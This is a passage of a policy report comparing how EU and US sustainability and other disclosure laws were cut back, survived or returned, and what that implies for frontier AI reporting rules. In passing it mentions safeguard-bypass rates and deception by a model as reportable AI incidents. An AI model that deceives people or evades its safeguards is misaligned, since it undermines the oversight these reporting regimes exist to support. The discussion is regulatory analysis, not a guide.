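| CSDDD: companies dropping out | – | None | About 70% |

Spaans's *Agreement on the CSRD/CS3D Omnibus Package* gives the final percentages. Proskauer's *Edging Closer to CSRD Clarity on Scope* gives a similar estimate for the CSRD, that 5% to 10% of the original companies remain covered. Volvo Group remains subject to both directives by a wide margin.

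A company now has to exceed both the employee and turnover limits to fall under the CSRD, so one far above a single limit can still be exempt. The law no longer covers a retailer with 4,000 employees and €400 million in turnover, or a commodity trader with 300 employees and €10 billion in turnover, although the trader's suppliers may do more damage than those of many companies that are still covered.

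### A company with 600 employees

Even the original CSDDD did not apply to a company such as a brake parts maker with 600 employees and €200 million in turnover that does not belong to a larger group. The CSRD's effect on such a company depends on whether its shares trade on a stock exchange.

A first-wave company that the new directive removes from scope has no duty to report from 2027. It published a report on 2024 and must still report on 2025 and 2026, unless its government uses an option in the directive to exempt it for those two years. An exempted company may therefore have built a reporting system that the law required for only one year.

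If the company is privately owned, it was in the second wave, because it has more than 250 employees and more than €50 million in turnover. Its first report was due in 2026. The stop-the-clock directive delayed that to 2028, and Directive 2026/470 then removed the duty, so the company never had to file one.

Customers can still ask their suppliers for sustainability information. When a truck maker collects information for its own sustainability report, it may not require a supplier with up to 1,000 employees to provide more than a new voluntary standard contains. If it asks for more, it must tell the supplier which questions go beyond the standard and that the supplier may refuse to answer them. This "value-chain cap" does not apply if the truck maker asks the same questions for due diligence or its own risk management. For due diligence, the amended CSDDD separately says that large companies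 should ask a business partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only for information they cannot reasonably get elsewhere.

### What the EU removed

The deepest cuts were to the due diligence directive. Companies no longer have to adopt a climate transition plan, a duty that the legislators judged disproportionate and legally uncertain. The directive also no longer sets a common EU rule on compensation, so each member state decides whether a company that neglects its duties owes damages. The EU requires full compensation only if national law makes the company liable. Member states also no longer have to let victims rely on these liability rules when foreign law, such as that of the country where a supplier's factory stands, would otherwise govern their claim.

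The remaining duties are weaker. A company starts with information it can reasonably obtain, generally without asking its suppliers, and investigates further only where harm seems most likely and most severe. If a supplier does not stop serious abuses, the company may have to suspend the relationship, but it never has to end it. The company must review its measures at least every five years, and fines cannot exceed 3% of worldwide turnover, the same ceiling as for AI developers under the AI Act. CMS's *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD* notes that the legislators also deleted a clause requiring the Commission to consider further due diligence duties for financial services.

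Less conspicuously, the directive extends the list of core duties on which member states may not set stricter rules than EU law, and it allows them to weaken older national due diligence laws, such as those in France and Germany, to match. This works much like pre-emption in the US, because the EU's lowered standard limits what national parliaments can require.

In the reporting directive, the legislators withdrew the Commission's mandate to write sector standards, so it can now issue only guidance in their place. They also dropped the plan to move from limited assurance to reasonable assurance, a stricter check, because it would have raised companies' costs. Volvo Group's figures for its trucks' lifetime emissions will therefore continue to get only limited assurance.

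### What survived

The EU kept the double materiality test. Narrowing the scope may have helped to save it, since most companies that objected to the test no longer have to apply it.

Limited assurance of sustainability reports remains compulsory, though the Commission now has until July 2027 to adopt standards for it. A consultation on the drafts opened in November 2026 and runs until January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026). Due diligence still extends beyond a company's direct suppliers.

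Both directives also require reviews that could lead to a wider scope again. The Commission has to assess by 30 April 2031 whether to bring smaller companies back under the CSRD, and by 26 July 2031 whether to restore the CSDDD's old thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million. It must report its findings but does not have to propose legislation. In the CSRD review, it has to weigh investors' need for data against the effect on competitiveness, and competitiveness was also the argument for the cuts. Bringing companies back would take a new majority in both the Parliament and the Council, but the Commission can adjust the CSRD's turnover threshold for inflation without new legislation.

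### The revised reporting standards

The companies that remain in scope will have less to report. EFRAG, the body that advises the Commission on reporting standards, proposed cutting the mandatory datapoints (the individual facts and figures that a company must provide) by 61%. The Commission adopted revised standards on 3 July 2026, and the cut is expected to lower reporting costs by more than 30% per company. Neither the Parliament nor the Council used its power to block the standards, and the EU published them in its Official Journal on 21 September, as Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* notes. They entered into force on 10 November and apply to financial years from 2027, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*. Companies may choose to use them for 2026.

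The explanatory part of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) lists the changes the Commission made to EFRAG's advice. EFRAG had written that companies are "not required to" report immaterial information, but in the final version they "shall not" report it, except in defined circumstances. Companies need to report human rights incidents only if the incidents are substantiated and verified. They may leave out information if disclosing it would seriously harm their commercial position, under conditions meant to keep this exceptional. Asset managers may leave out investments they manage under a client's mandate.

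Companies can also now choose whether to use financial control or operational control to decide which emissions count as their own. If a truck maker runs a foundry that another company controls financially, the foundry's emissions count as the truck maker's own under operational control but may not under financial control. Comparing two truck makers' Scope 1 figures will therefore take more care, which weakens one of the advantages of prescribed standards.

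The EU removed the requirement for companies to have a climate transition plan, but a company that publishes one must still disclose if its targets are incompatible with limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

In *Revised EU sustainability reporting standards adopted*, the public interest law organisation Frank Bold criticises changes that it believes leave gaps in the information without reducing companies' work, but it considers the core of the standards intact.

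### The case for the cuts and the case against them

The reformers presented the cuts as a way to pay for the green transition. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on simplification omnibus I and II* argues that companies free of excessive burdens can grow, create jobs and attract the money they need to become sustainable. Drawing on Draghi, the Commission added that heavy regulation holds European companies back against foreign rivals, keeps new firms out of markets and may raise prices for consumers. The directive's preamble argues more specifically that the largest companies have the greatest effects on people and the environment, the most influence over their suppliers and the most money to spend on compliance. On this reasoning, limiting the law to them gives up less than one might expect from the number of companies exempted. Smaller companies can still report voluntarily.

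Critics replied that the word "simplification" was misleading. Theresa Spandel of Climate & Company, a research organisation, said the original proposal "doesn’t streamline sustainability policy—it weakens it". In her view, it abandoned thousands of companies already working on transparency and penalised those that had acted responsibly. *Smoke Out of the Building*, by NOVA BHRE, a Portuguese university centre on business and human rights, also argues that the package did more than simplify administration and that it raised doubts about the EU's wider commitments.

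The critics are right that the law does more than simplify companies' duties. It clarifies definitions and cuts datapoints, but it also exempts some companies entirely and removes a right by deleting a liability rule. Whether the cuts were a mistake depends on how much good the reports would have done. The Commission's staff document estimates that Europe's green goals require about €620 billion a year in extra investment, most of it from private sources. That is one reason to worry, because private investors will now have comparable data on far fewer companies. The reformers' argument about size is a partial answer, because a few very large companies probably account for much of the harm, but the Commission did not publish an impact assessment that tested it.

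### Why the EU cut its own laws

A single legislative history can show when each pressure appeared and at what stage each cut entered the text, but it cannot show what would have happened without one of those pressures. For instance, there is no comparison case with the same elections but no Draghi report. The history also records the reasons politicians gave, which may not be their actual reasons.

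Reporting burden is the longest-documented explanation for the cuts. Companies complained about it in 2023, before the elections, and the European Parliament and Council cited evidence that small suppliers receive disproportionate requests for information. But the burden explains why the EU began revising the laws better than it explains what the EU cut. The value-chain cap addresses the complaint about suppliers even without the exemption for nine in ten reporting companies. The liability rule would have created little paperwork directly, though companies might have documented more to protect themselves in court. Complaints about the cost of the CSDDD were based on forecasts, because no company had yet complied with it.

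National governments probably did most to set the final thresholds. The directive's thresholds match those in the Council's position of June 2025, five months before the Parliament found its new majority. In early 2024, before the elections, governments had already refused to approve the CSDDD until its employee threshold was raised from 500 to 1,000. In May 2025 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for scrapping it.

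The new majority in the Parliament mattered more for the climate transition plans. The Commission and the Council had both wanted to keep a weaker duty to have such a plan, but the Parliament deleted the duty in its position of November 2025. The vote also showed that the European People's Party no longer needed the centre-left to pass such a law, which weakened the centre-left's bargaining position in the final negotiations. The Parliament had also wanted to limit the CSRD to companies with more than 1,750 employees, but the final figure was 1,000.

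The influence of company lobbying is harder to measure. ESG News reports that the Commission met privately with industry representatives before it published the proposal, which fits the Ombudsman's finding that it did not consult a balanced range of stakeholders. This shows that companies had better access than their critics, but not that they changed the outcome, since the Commission had already promised to reduce burdens and may have invited people who agreed with it.

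Foreign governments also pressed for cuts. In December 2024 Qatar's energy minister threatened to stop gas deliveries to Europe if member states strictly enforced the CSDDD. In a joint statement with the US in August 2025, the EU promised to try to keep the two directives from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. The Commission had announced its plan for an omnibus in November 2024, so these events cannot have started the rollback, but they may have deepened it. Qatar objected specifically to the requirement for transition plans, which the Parliament deleted in autumn 2025. The Parliament's new majority also wanted it deleted, and the timing is not enough to separate the two influences.

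Most of these pressures could also affect the EU's rules for frontier AI. The competitiveness argument applies no matter how many companies a law covers, and the EU has since delayed some duties under the AI Act. Foreign pressure could be stronger because most of the developers are American. The main difference is that frontier AI rules do not lead to questionnaires for thousands of small suppliers, which were the longest-standing complaint in the ESG case. The EU also has less room to repeat the cut it relied on most, which was to exempt nine in ten companies while keeping the directives in force for the biggest. Perhaps 15 to 25 providers fall under the AI Act's heavier duties, so raising the threshold would relieve only a handful. Politicians who wanted to help the industry would have to delay or soften the duties of the largest developers.

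## How the US federal climate disclosure rule failed before it took effect

Some companies were already following the EU's laws when the EU cut them back, but the SEC's climate disclosure rule never took effect. The agency adopted it in March 2024, suspended it a month later, stopped defending it in court in March 2025 and proposed to rescind it in May 2026. Congress did not repeal the rule, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

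### From guidance to a narrower rule

American public companies have had to disclose some environmental matters since the 1970s, such as the material effects of environmental regulation on their earnings. In 2010 the SEC issued guidance on how its general disclosure rules apply to climate change. The guidance created no new duties. It explained that a company might have to discuss the material effects of climate change on the company when describing its business, lawsuits, main risks or financial results.

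In 2018, investors with more than $5 trillion in assets supported a petition for a rule on ESG disclosure. Jill Fisch co-wrote the petition, so she was not neutral when she and Amelia Miazad later explained why the climate rule failed.

In March 2022, the SEC proposed a rule that would have required companies to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions, in some cases their Scope 3 emissions, and how they manage climate risks. Newsday reported that the rule drew more than 24,000 comments over two years. Hester Peirce, a commissioner who opposed the proposal, said that "we are not the securities and environment commission, at least not yet".

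The SEC adopted a narrower version by three votes to two on 6 March 2024. It dropped Scope 3, which accounts for almost all of a truck maker's emissions. Only larger companies had to report Scope 1 and 2, and only if those emissions were material. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) counts about 2,900 of 6,766 companies as large enough. Some duties applied to companies of every size, with no materiality test. Every company had to describe any role its board played in overseeing climate risks, and to report losses and expenses from severe weather if they were at least $100,000 and reached 1% of pre-tax profit or loss.

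### How the case stalled

Opponents challenged the rule in six federal appeals courts within days. They included Republican-led states, business groups and oilfield companies, but also the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had wanted a stronger rule. One court briefly suspended the rule. A judicial panel then sent all the cases to the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court in St. Louis, where they became *Iowa v. SEC*.

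On 4 April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule until the litigation ended, to spare companies the uncertainty of preparing for a rule that a court might strike down. The commissioners who had adopted the rule were still in charge, so this was not yet an attempt to get rid of it. But because of the suspension, companies did not start reporting, and the case was still open when Donald Trump won the presidential election that November.

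Under its new leadership, the SEC voted on 27 March 2025 to stop defending the rule. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia, which had joined the case to defend it, asked the court to pause the proceedings. The SEC wanted the judges to decide, and told the court in July that it would neither defend nor reconsider the rule for the time being. If the court had struck down the rule, the SEC would not have had to repeal it, and the decision could have stopped a later Commission from adopting a similar one.

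In September 2025 the Eighth Circuit put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the normal procedure, with public comment, or defended it again. The SEC did not choose until 7 May 2026, when its lawyer told the court that the agency would reconsider the rule and had sent a proposal to rescind it to the White House office that reviews regulations (Rady, 2026). The challengers then asked the court to strike the rule down without waiting. The states that supported the rule objected, and the court denied the request on 21 May (Climate Litigation Database, *Iowa v. Securities & Exchange Commission*).

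The SEC voted unanimously on 29 May to propose rescinding the rule (Duane Morris, *SEC Proposes Rule Amendments to Expand Retail Access to Private Markets*, 2026). Public comment closed on 3 August. Pension managers defended the rule as a source of information they could not always get elsewhere (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). A coalition of state financial officers supported the rescission (West Kentucky Star, *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*). By early December 2026 there was no sign of a final vote, so the rule formally remains in place but has no effect.

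Rescission may not end the dispute. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the Eighth Circuit could dismiss the case as moot, and that investors or advocacy groups could then sue over the rescission itself. A dismissal would leave open whether the SEC had the power to adopt the rule, and a future Commission could try again.

### Fisch and Miazad's explanation

Fisch and Miazad begin by noting that the SEC proposed its rule in 2022, just as the backlash against ESG was becoming stronger and better organised. Investors had long grouped climate change with social causes such as racial and gender diversity, though some people in sustainable investing had wanted to separate them. This grouping let opponents present climate risk as a social value that had little to do with a company's finances.

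That criticism was especially damaging to the SEC because its mandate covers investors and markets but not the climate. The Environmental Protection Agency deals with environmental harm but cannot require financial disclosures, so no federal agency has a clear mandate to issue a rule that serves both purposes. The more the rule's supporters stressed its benefits to the climate, the easier it became to argue that the SEC was doing another agency's job.

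The Supreme Court then weakened the SEC's position. In June 2022, three months after the SEC proposed its rule, the court formally endorsed the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright*, three months after the SEC adopted the rule in 2024, the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

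Fisch and Miazad's last factor is the SEC's loss of independence. No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to one party, and their terms are staggered so that a new president cannot replace them all at once. But President Trump nominated no Democrats to the vacant seats, and by March 2026 the SEC had only three commissioners, all Republicans. A February 2025 executive order also requires the agency to submit its proposed rules to the White House. The unanimous vote to rescind the rule is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds.

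### Whether the rule was simply unlawful or too costly

The SEC's current leadership explains the failure more simply, saying that the agency had no power to adopt the rule and that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. If that is right, we can learn little from the failure about disclosure laws with firmer legal authority.

The legal argument is about the Securities Act of 1933, which lists 32 items that a company must disclose when it sells securities to the public. The SEC may add others that are "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The SEC now reads this to mean that additions must resemble the listed items, which concern a company's business and finances. It considers emissions and internal carbon prices too different from those items to qualify.

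The text only partly supports this reading. The SEC takes the phrase "comparable character" from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, where it applies when the agency replaces an item that does not suit a class of companies. The provision of the 1933 act that lets the SEC add items has no such wording. But courts have long held that "public interest" in a statute does not mean the public good in general, and the SEC concluded in 1975 that it could not usually require disclosure just to promote social goals. Scholars disagreed when the SEC proposed the rule. One group told the agency it had the authority, while 21 law and finance professors accused it of serving a small group of investors.

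The SEC also argues that the rule would have changed how companies behave, because boards would pay more attention to climate change if they had to report on it. It considers this an intrusion on the states, which traditionally regulate how companies are run. This argument creates a problem for people who support disclosure as a way to improve conduct, because evidence that it works could also be evidence that an agency has exceeded its authority. A state legislature doesn't face the same objection, because it can regulate conduct directly.

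The SEC's strongest argument about cost is that a company would have had to measure its emissions before it could decide whether they were material, so it could have spent a lot and still ended up reporting nothing. The burden would have varied greatly between companies, however. More than 90% of S&P 500 companies already disclosed Scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2024, but only 23% of all the companies whose data the SEC analysed reported either for 2023.

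The biggest change between the rule's adoption and the March 2025 vote was in who ran the SEC. Neither the law nor the cost fully explains why the agency changed its mind. The SEC uses the 2024 cost estimates, updated for inflation, and reaches the opposite conclusion. *Loper Bright* weakened its legal position before the vote, but the statute was the same, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled against the agency.

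The SEC's cybersecurity rule had much in common with the climate rule, but it took effect and companies complied. The SEC adopted it in July 2023, also by three votes to two, and it too singled out one kind of risk and relied on the SEC's general powers. It requires companies to report a material cyber incident within four business days and to explain every year how they manage cyber risks, including the board's role (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*). A cyberattack usually hurts the company itself, and neither party had made cybersecurity disclosure part of a wider political fight. The cyber rule was also much less demanding, so the comparison doesn't establish that politics caused the climate rule's failure. It does suggest that the SEC's limited mandate was not enough by itself to defeat a rule.

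The most plausible explanation is both legal and political. Legal doubts led the SEC to suspend the rule, and the suspension lasted until opponents of the rule took over the agency. The challengers might well have won in court, given the Supreme Court's recent decisions, but the delay was long enough that they didn't have to.

### The campaign against ESG

The climate rule was one target of a broader campaign against ESG. Twenty-one states have adopted anti-ESG laws, many of them based on models from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Under the foundation's model law for state pensions, a fund manager who presses companies to cut or disclose emissions beyond what the law requires counts as pursuing a social or political aim, not a financial one. Many state laws bar public pension funds from using such managers. Legislatures have thus decided whether climate risk is financially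 material, a question the SEC had left to each company.

Texas has gone furthest. It keeps a list of financial firms and more than 300 investment funds that it accuses of boycotting fossil fuel companies, and it bars them from certain state business. In November 2024 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest asset managers, alleging that they broke antitrust law by using their influence to push up the price of coal. Vanguard agreed to settle for $29.5 million, in a deal Paxton announced in early 2026. The settlement shows other investors that joint action on climate can be expensive, though it doesn't establish that Paxton's theory was right.

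BlackRock's retreat shows how such pressure can work. In 2018 its chief executive, Larry Fink, wrote to other chief executives that companies should benefit society as well as make a profit. In 2022 BlackRock publicly supported consistent climate disclosure. A year later Fink said he had stopped using the term ESG because both the far left and the far right had "weaponized" it. The firm then supported fewer ESG proposals at shareholder meetings, left investor climate alliances and cut back its funds that exclude oil and gas. Texas removed it from the list in June 2025. The SEC's rule had lost one of its most influential supporters, though BlackRock also had business reasons to reconsider, since investors were withdrawing money from ESG funds.

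The campaign also targeted companies that were following foreign law. In 2025, state attorneys general warned Microsoft, Google and Meta about the EU's two sustainability directives and threatened to investigate whether compliance would violate state laws against ESG investing. Companies often deal with differing state standards by following the strictest one, but that does not work when one government may punish what another requires. The attorneys general relied on laws that states had written for ESG, so they would need other grounds to object to an AI safety framework.

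A federal court also limited the campaign in February 2026, when it declared the Texas law on fossil fuel boycotts unconstitutional. Congress had held hearings and considered bills against ESG investing but had not passed any as of March 2026, according to Fisch and Miazad.

Companies have changed their language more than their reporting. People in the industry told Fisch and Miazad informally that companies were removing the term ESG from reports and avoiding new net-zero promises, but still disclosing climate information. Consistent with this, SEC staff found at least one term such as "climate change" or "greenhouse gas" in 79% of annual reports from the largest class of filers in 2024 and 81% in 2025. But a keyword count can't show whether the passages became vaguer, and companies that spent years building reporting systems may keep using them for a while before cutting back.

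### What companies must still disclose

The 2010 guidance still applies, as do the general rules behind it. Courts treat a fact as material if it is quite likely to matter to a reasonable investor deciding whether to buy or sell. For an uncertain event, they consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A power company that expects to close a coal plant early because of a new state law has to tell investors if the closure would noticeably reduce its profits. It can face legal action if it hides the problem or describes it misleadingly.

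However, the general duty doesn't require the same facts from every company. One power company might give its expected loss in dollars while another says only that regulation could affect its results. Neither necessarily has to state its emissions or have them checked. The SEC prefers this approach because it lets each company focus on what matters to its own business. But an investor comparing 50 power companies has to do more work and still can't answer some questions from the reports.

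Other rules fill some of the gaps. California's emissions reporting law remains in force, though a court has blocked its companion law on climate risks. Large insurers answer a climate survey for state regulators. Industrial sites that directly emit more than 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year report to the Environmental Protection Agency, but in September 2025 the agency proposed ending most of this programme.

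The SEC also expects companies to keep disclosing voluntarily when investors want more, but it has been weakening one of the ways investors ask, the shareholder proposal. Investors put these proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, and they helped make emissions reporting common among large companies. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) explains that the votes are not binding, but companies can feel pressure to take them seriously. In 2025 the SEC made it easier for companies to exclude proposals on social and environmental issues, and in September 2026 it moved to rescind federal rules on shareholder proposals. Experts told Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, that a lawsuit could challenge and pause the change. If the change goes ahead, the voluntary reporting the SEC relies on may become less common.

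In its proposal, the SEC also cites the EU's cuts as evidence that detailed climate reporting was a mistake. It puts the share of companies leaving the EU's reporting directive at about 80%, which matches the Commission's original plan, but the final law removed about 90%. More importantly, each government that retreats gives the next one an argument for doing the same. A rollback of AI reporting in one place could therefore spread even if the law there failed for local reasons.

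### Governing AI through the SEC

Strauss and colleagues propose a five-part plan to use the SEC's disclosure system for AI. They argue that regulators should look at how AI affects a company's operations, customers and results, instead of setting technical thresholds.

| Proposal | Precedent | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on which AI risks and incidents are material | Cybersecurity guidance of 2011 | SEC staff |
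| Prompt reports of material AI incidents | Cybersecurity rule of 2023 | The SEC, by a new rule |
| A section on AI in every annual report | Cybersecurity rule of 2023 | The SEC, by a new rule |
| Action against false claims about AI | Existing fraud cases | The SEC |
| Fewer ways for large companies to stay private | The law before 2012 | Congress and the SEC |

To show that current disclosure is inadequate, they collected 7,856 AI-related filings that public companies made between major reports from November 2022 to September 2025. A language model classified about two thirds of those with enough text as positive and fewer than a fifth as negative. Most concerned business deals or financial results, and few discussed risks. This fits their claim that companies announce good news about AI and keep quiet about bad news. But the filings cannot show how many material incidents went unreported,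 and positive filings may outnumber negative ones simply because companies signed more AI contracts than they had serious AI failures.

The plan avoids some of the climate rule's problems. It bases disclosure on financial materiality, as the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, also wants. It does not require companies to provide data from every supplier, and AI was not part of the ESG movement that the states attacked. The incident report would be the easiest part to defend, because a company would have to file one only when an AI failure meaningfully affected its business, for example when a model mispriced loans or an outage interrupted a service.

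The annual section is more vulnerable. Companies would have to explain who oversees AI, how they test it and what they do when it fails. The SEC now objects to similar requirements in the climate rule because they single out one kind of risk and may push companies to manage it in a certain way. According to a statement in the Washington Examiner's *SEC proposes rolling back controversial Biden climate disclosure rules* (2026), any disclosure duty should, among other things, "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". Strauss and colleagues hope their plan will encourage companies to reduce risks, so they would have to persuade the SEC that this is different from dictating what companies do.

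The suggested guidance could also revive the complaint that companies must take measurements before they can decide whether they need to report. It lists warning signs that should make a company consider filing a report, including unusual changes in the rate of harmful outputs or of successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A company would need to track these rates continuously to notice a change. AI developers often track them already, but a regional bank that uses a chatbot may not.

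That bank would be covered because the plan applies to every public company that uses AI in a way that matters to its business. It could affect thousands of companies, compared with perhaps a dozen large developers under the state AI laws. Covering so few companies is one of the main political advantages of frontier AI laws, and the plan would give it up.

It would also miss much of what those laws are for. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion believes that a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone carry out an attack that would cost the developer $50 billion. Its expected loss is $50 million, or 0.005% of its value. Investors might reasonably ignore a loss that small, but the people the attack might kill would still care about the risk. California's law covers catastrophic risks regardless of their effect on the share price, and it requires reports of some incidents, such as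 certain kinds of deception by a model, even if the company loses no money.

The SEC's regular reporting duties also did not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues published their plan in October 2025, because both companies were private. Until 2012, a company generally had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record. Congress then raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or professional investors, and stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. A fund with many investors can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want to count those funds' investors individually and restrict how much a company can raise privately. Anthropic went public in November 2026 without any such change, so it now has the general duty to disclose material risks. But a safety regime that applies only to companies that choose to sell shares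 to the public would leave out any developer that can raise enough money elsewhere.

Guidance is the part of the plan that the present SEC is most likely to adopt, since it would only explain duties that companies already have. It is also the part that a later Commission could most easily withdraw. The 2010 climate guidance has still outlasted the rule meant to go beyond it, though the SEC has now asked the public whether to revise the guidance too.

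## Disclosure laws that lasted or came back

People compare the EU's directives and the SEC's climate rule with AI reporting because governments cut those rules, so they are a biased sample. Companies complained about the cost of ESG mandates, but they complain about the cost of most mandates, including some that have lasted for decades. Those complaints therefore may not explain the rollback. To find out which features help a disclosure law last, we also need to study laws that survived an attack or came back after one.

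Looking only at surviving laws is also misleading. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist, told a Niskanen Center podcast in 2021 that people think government programmes last forever because they see survivors such as Social Security and not the programmes that ended. He recalled a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which found that a programme in its first ten years has a 4% to 5% chance each year of changing substantially or ending, and a 1% chance of ending. At those rates, between a third and two fifths of programmes change substantially or end within a decade, and about a tenth end. The risk may be higher for disclosure laws, because spending programmes have recipients who will defend them. Even without a backlash against ESG, we should expect a fair number of young mandates to be cut.

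### Toxic releases

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) in 1986, two years after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories must report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of fifteen American disclosure systems, describes the law as a compromise. Manufacturers and President Reagan's EPA had opposed it. Congress kept the list of chemicals short, let companies estimate their releases, and did not require them to assess how toxic those releases were.

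In December 2006 the EPA loosened the Toxics Release Inventory rules, as parts of the small-business lobby had urged, according to SEJ's *EPA Reverses Bush-Era Toxics Release Inventory Blackout* (2009). A factory that handles little of a chemical may file a short certification instead of a detailed report. The EPA raised the limit for most chemicals from 500 pounds of waste a year to 5,000, of which the factory could release up to 2,000 into the environment (EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule* gives the new limits). A plant that released 1,800 pounds of a solvent and recycled another 3,000 could now report only that it had stayed below the limits.

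The change lasted just over two years. In March 2009, a section of a large budget law declared the 2006 rule void and barred the EPA from spending money on it. Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* names Senator Frank Lautenberg, a long-standing advocate of strict chemical regulation, as the section's author. The EPA (2009) restored the old requirements in April without asking for public comment, because Congress had left it no discretion. The reversal was easy once a new president was willing to sign it, because the 1986 law was still in place and factories had 20 years of experience with the detailed form.

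### Audits of internal controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, with a 99 to 0 vote in the Senate, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires a public company's managers to assess the controls that keep its accounts accurate, such as whether one employee can both approve and make a payment. It also requires an outside auditor to check those controls. The SEC first estimated that the act's disclosure requirements would cost each company an average of about $90,000 extra, but Fung, Graham and Weil note that later estimates were many times higher.

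Companies whose publicly held shares were worth at least $75 million began having these audits in late 2004. The SEC postponed the audit several times for smaller companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, before they had ever had to have one. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies with less than $1 billion in revenue for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted more companies with revenue below $100 million. In 2007 regulators made the audit cheaper for large companies by letting auditors concentrate on the riskiest areas, but they still required it.

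The EU also rolled back its reporting directive, first delaying it and then exempting most of the companies that had not yet filed. Both cases suggest that a reporting duty is especially at risk just before companies first have to comply.

### Payments by oil and mining companies

Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the SEC to make oil, gas and mining companies report what they pay to governments for each project, so that people in countries such as Nigeria or Angola can see how much their governments receive.

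The SEC adopted a rule in 2012, and a federal judge struck it down a year later in *American Petroleum Institute v. SEC*. He found that the SEC had misread the statute as requiring it to publish each company's full report, and that it had not justified refusing to exempt payments in countries that ban such disclosure. The SEC was slow to write a replacement, so the charity Oxfam America sued, and in 2015 another court made the agency set a timetable. The SEC adopted a new rule in June 2016. In February 2017 Congress cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber overturn a recent rule with the president's signature, and then bars the agency from issuing one that is substantially the same.

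But Congress had not repealed section 1504, so the SEC still had to issue a rule, and it had to differ from the previous one. The agency adopted its third version in December 2020. Companies filed the first reports under it in 2024, 14 years after the law passed.

The surviving 2020 rule is weaker than the 2016 version, which defined a project as roughly the operations under one contract. The 2020 rule lets a company combine all its similar oil operations within a state or province, so people living next to an oil field may not be able to tell what the company paid for that field. It also exempts smaller companies. Meanwhile, the EU and Canada had adopted their own laws, which made some of the same companies publish more detailed figures.

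No statute like section 1504 requires the SEC to have a climate rule, so if the agency rescinds the rule, it will not have to write another.

### Greenhouse gases

The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program is the comparison case closest to ESG. In December 2007 Congress gave the EPA money to write a reporting rule for large emitters, and the agency adopted the rule in 2009. According to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026), about 8,200 emitters now report every year, and the EPA has used their data to compile the world's most complete inventory of greenhouse gas emissions.

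In September 2025, the EPA proposed ending the reporting duty for 46 of the programme's 47 categories of emitter. The exception is oil and gas. The proposal, *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, would end reporting for local gas distribution and suspend it for the rest of the industry until the 2034 reporting year. Congress has postponed to that year a fee for excess methane, which a 2022 law makes some oil and gas companies pay and which is calculated from these reports. The EPA thus proposed to suspend reporting, rather than end it, where a statute depends on the reports.

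In February 2026 the EPA moved the deadline for 2025 greenhouse gas reports from 31 March to 30 October (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for the delay (NAM, *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*). The EPA expected to have finished the repeal by the new deadline. In mid-October, Jones still described the agency's wider deregulation, including changes to reporting programmes, as a mix of final repeals and pending proposals (*EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift*, 2026). It is unclear whether the EPA finished this particular repeal on time.

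Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, found the oil and gas industry trying to weaken methane reporting while saving the federal reporting programme it relies on. The industry's support may help preserve a reduced version. But the EPA proposed repealing the programme after some 15 years of reports, so a disclosure law isn't safe from repeal just because companies have started filing under it.

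### Why some disclosure laws improve

Fung, Graham and Weil begin by asking why disclosure laws survive at all. These laws usually start in a crisis, and public attention soon moves on. A small group of companies pays for the reports while a large, scattered public benefits, so the companies have more reason to organise than the public does. Fung, Graham and Weil take this argument from the political scientist James Q. Wilson.

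By Wilson's logic, a dozen rich companies can organise more easily than 50,000 ordinary ones, which is a reason to doubt that AI reporting laws are safe from rollback because they cover so few developers. The case histories suggest that both views are partly right. Small companies won exemptions from the audit rule and the EU's directives, where lawmakers could present themselves as helping ordinary businesses. The large oil companies didn't have that appeal, but they had an effective trade association and good lawyers, and they held off a clear instruction from Congress for years. AI developers are much more like the oil companies.

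A disclosure system is sustainable, in the book's terms, if over time it covers more of the problem, its information becomes more accurate, and more people use it. This is more likely when the law has political support, either from reporting companies that gain from it or from people who use the reports and organise to defend it.

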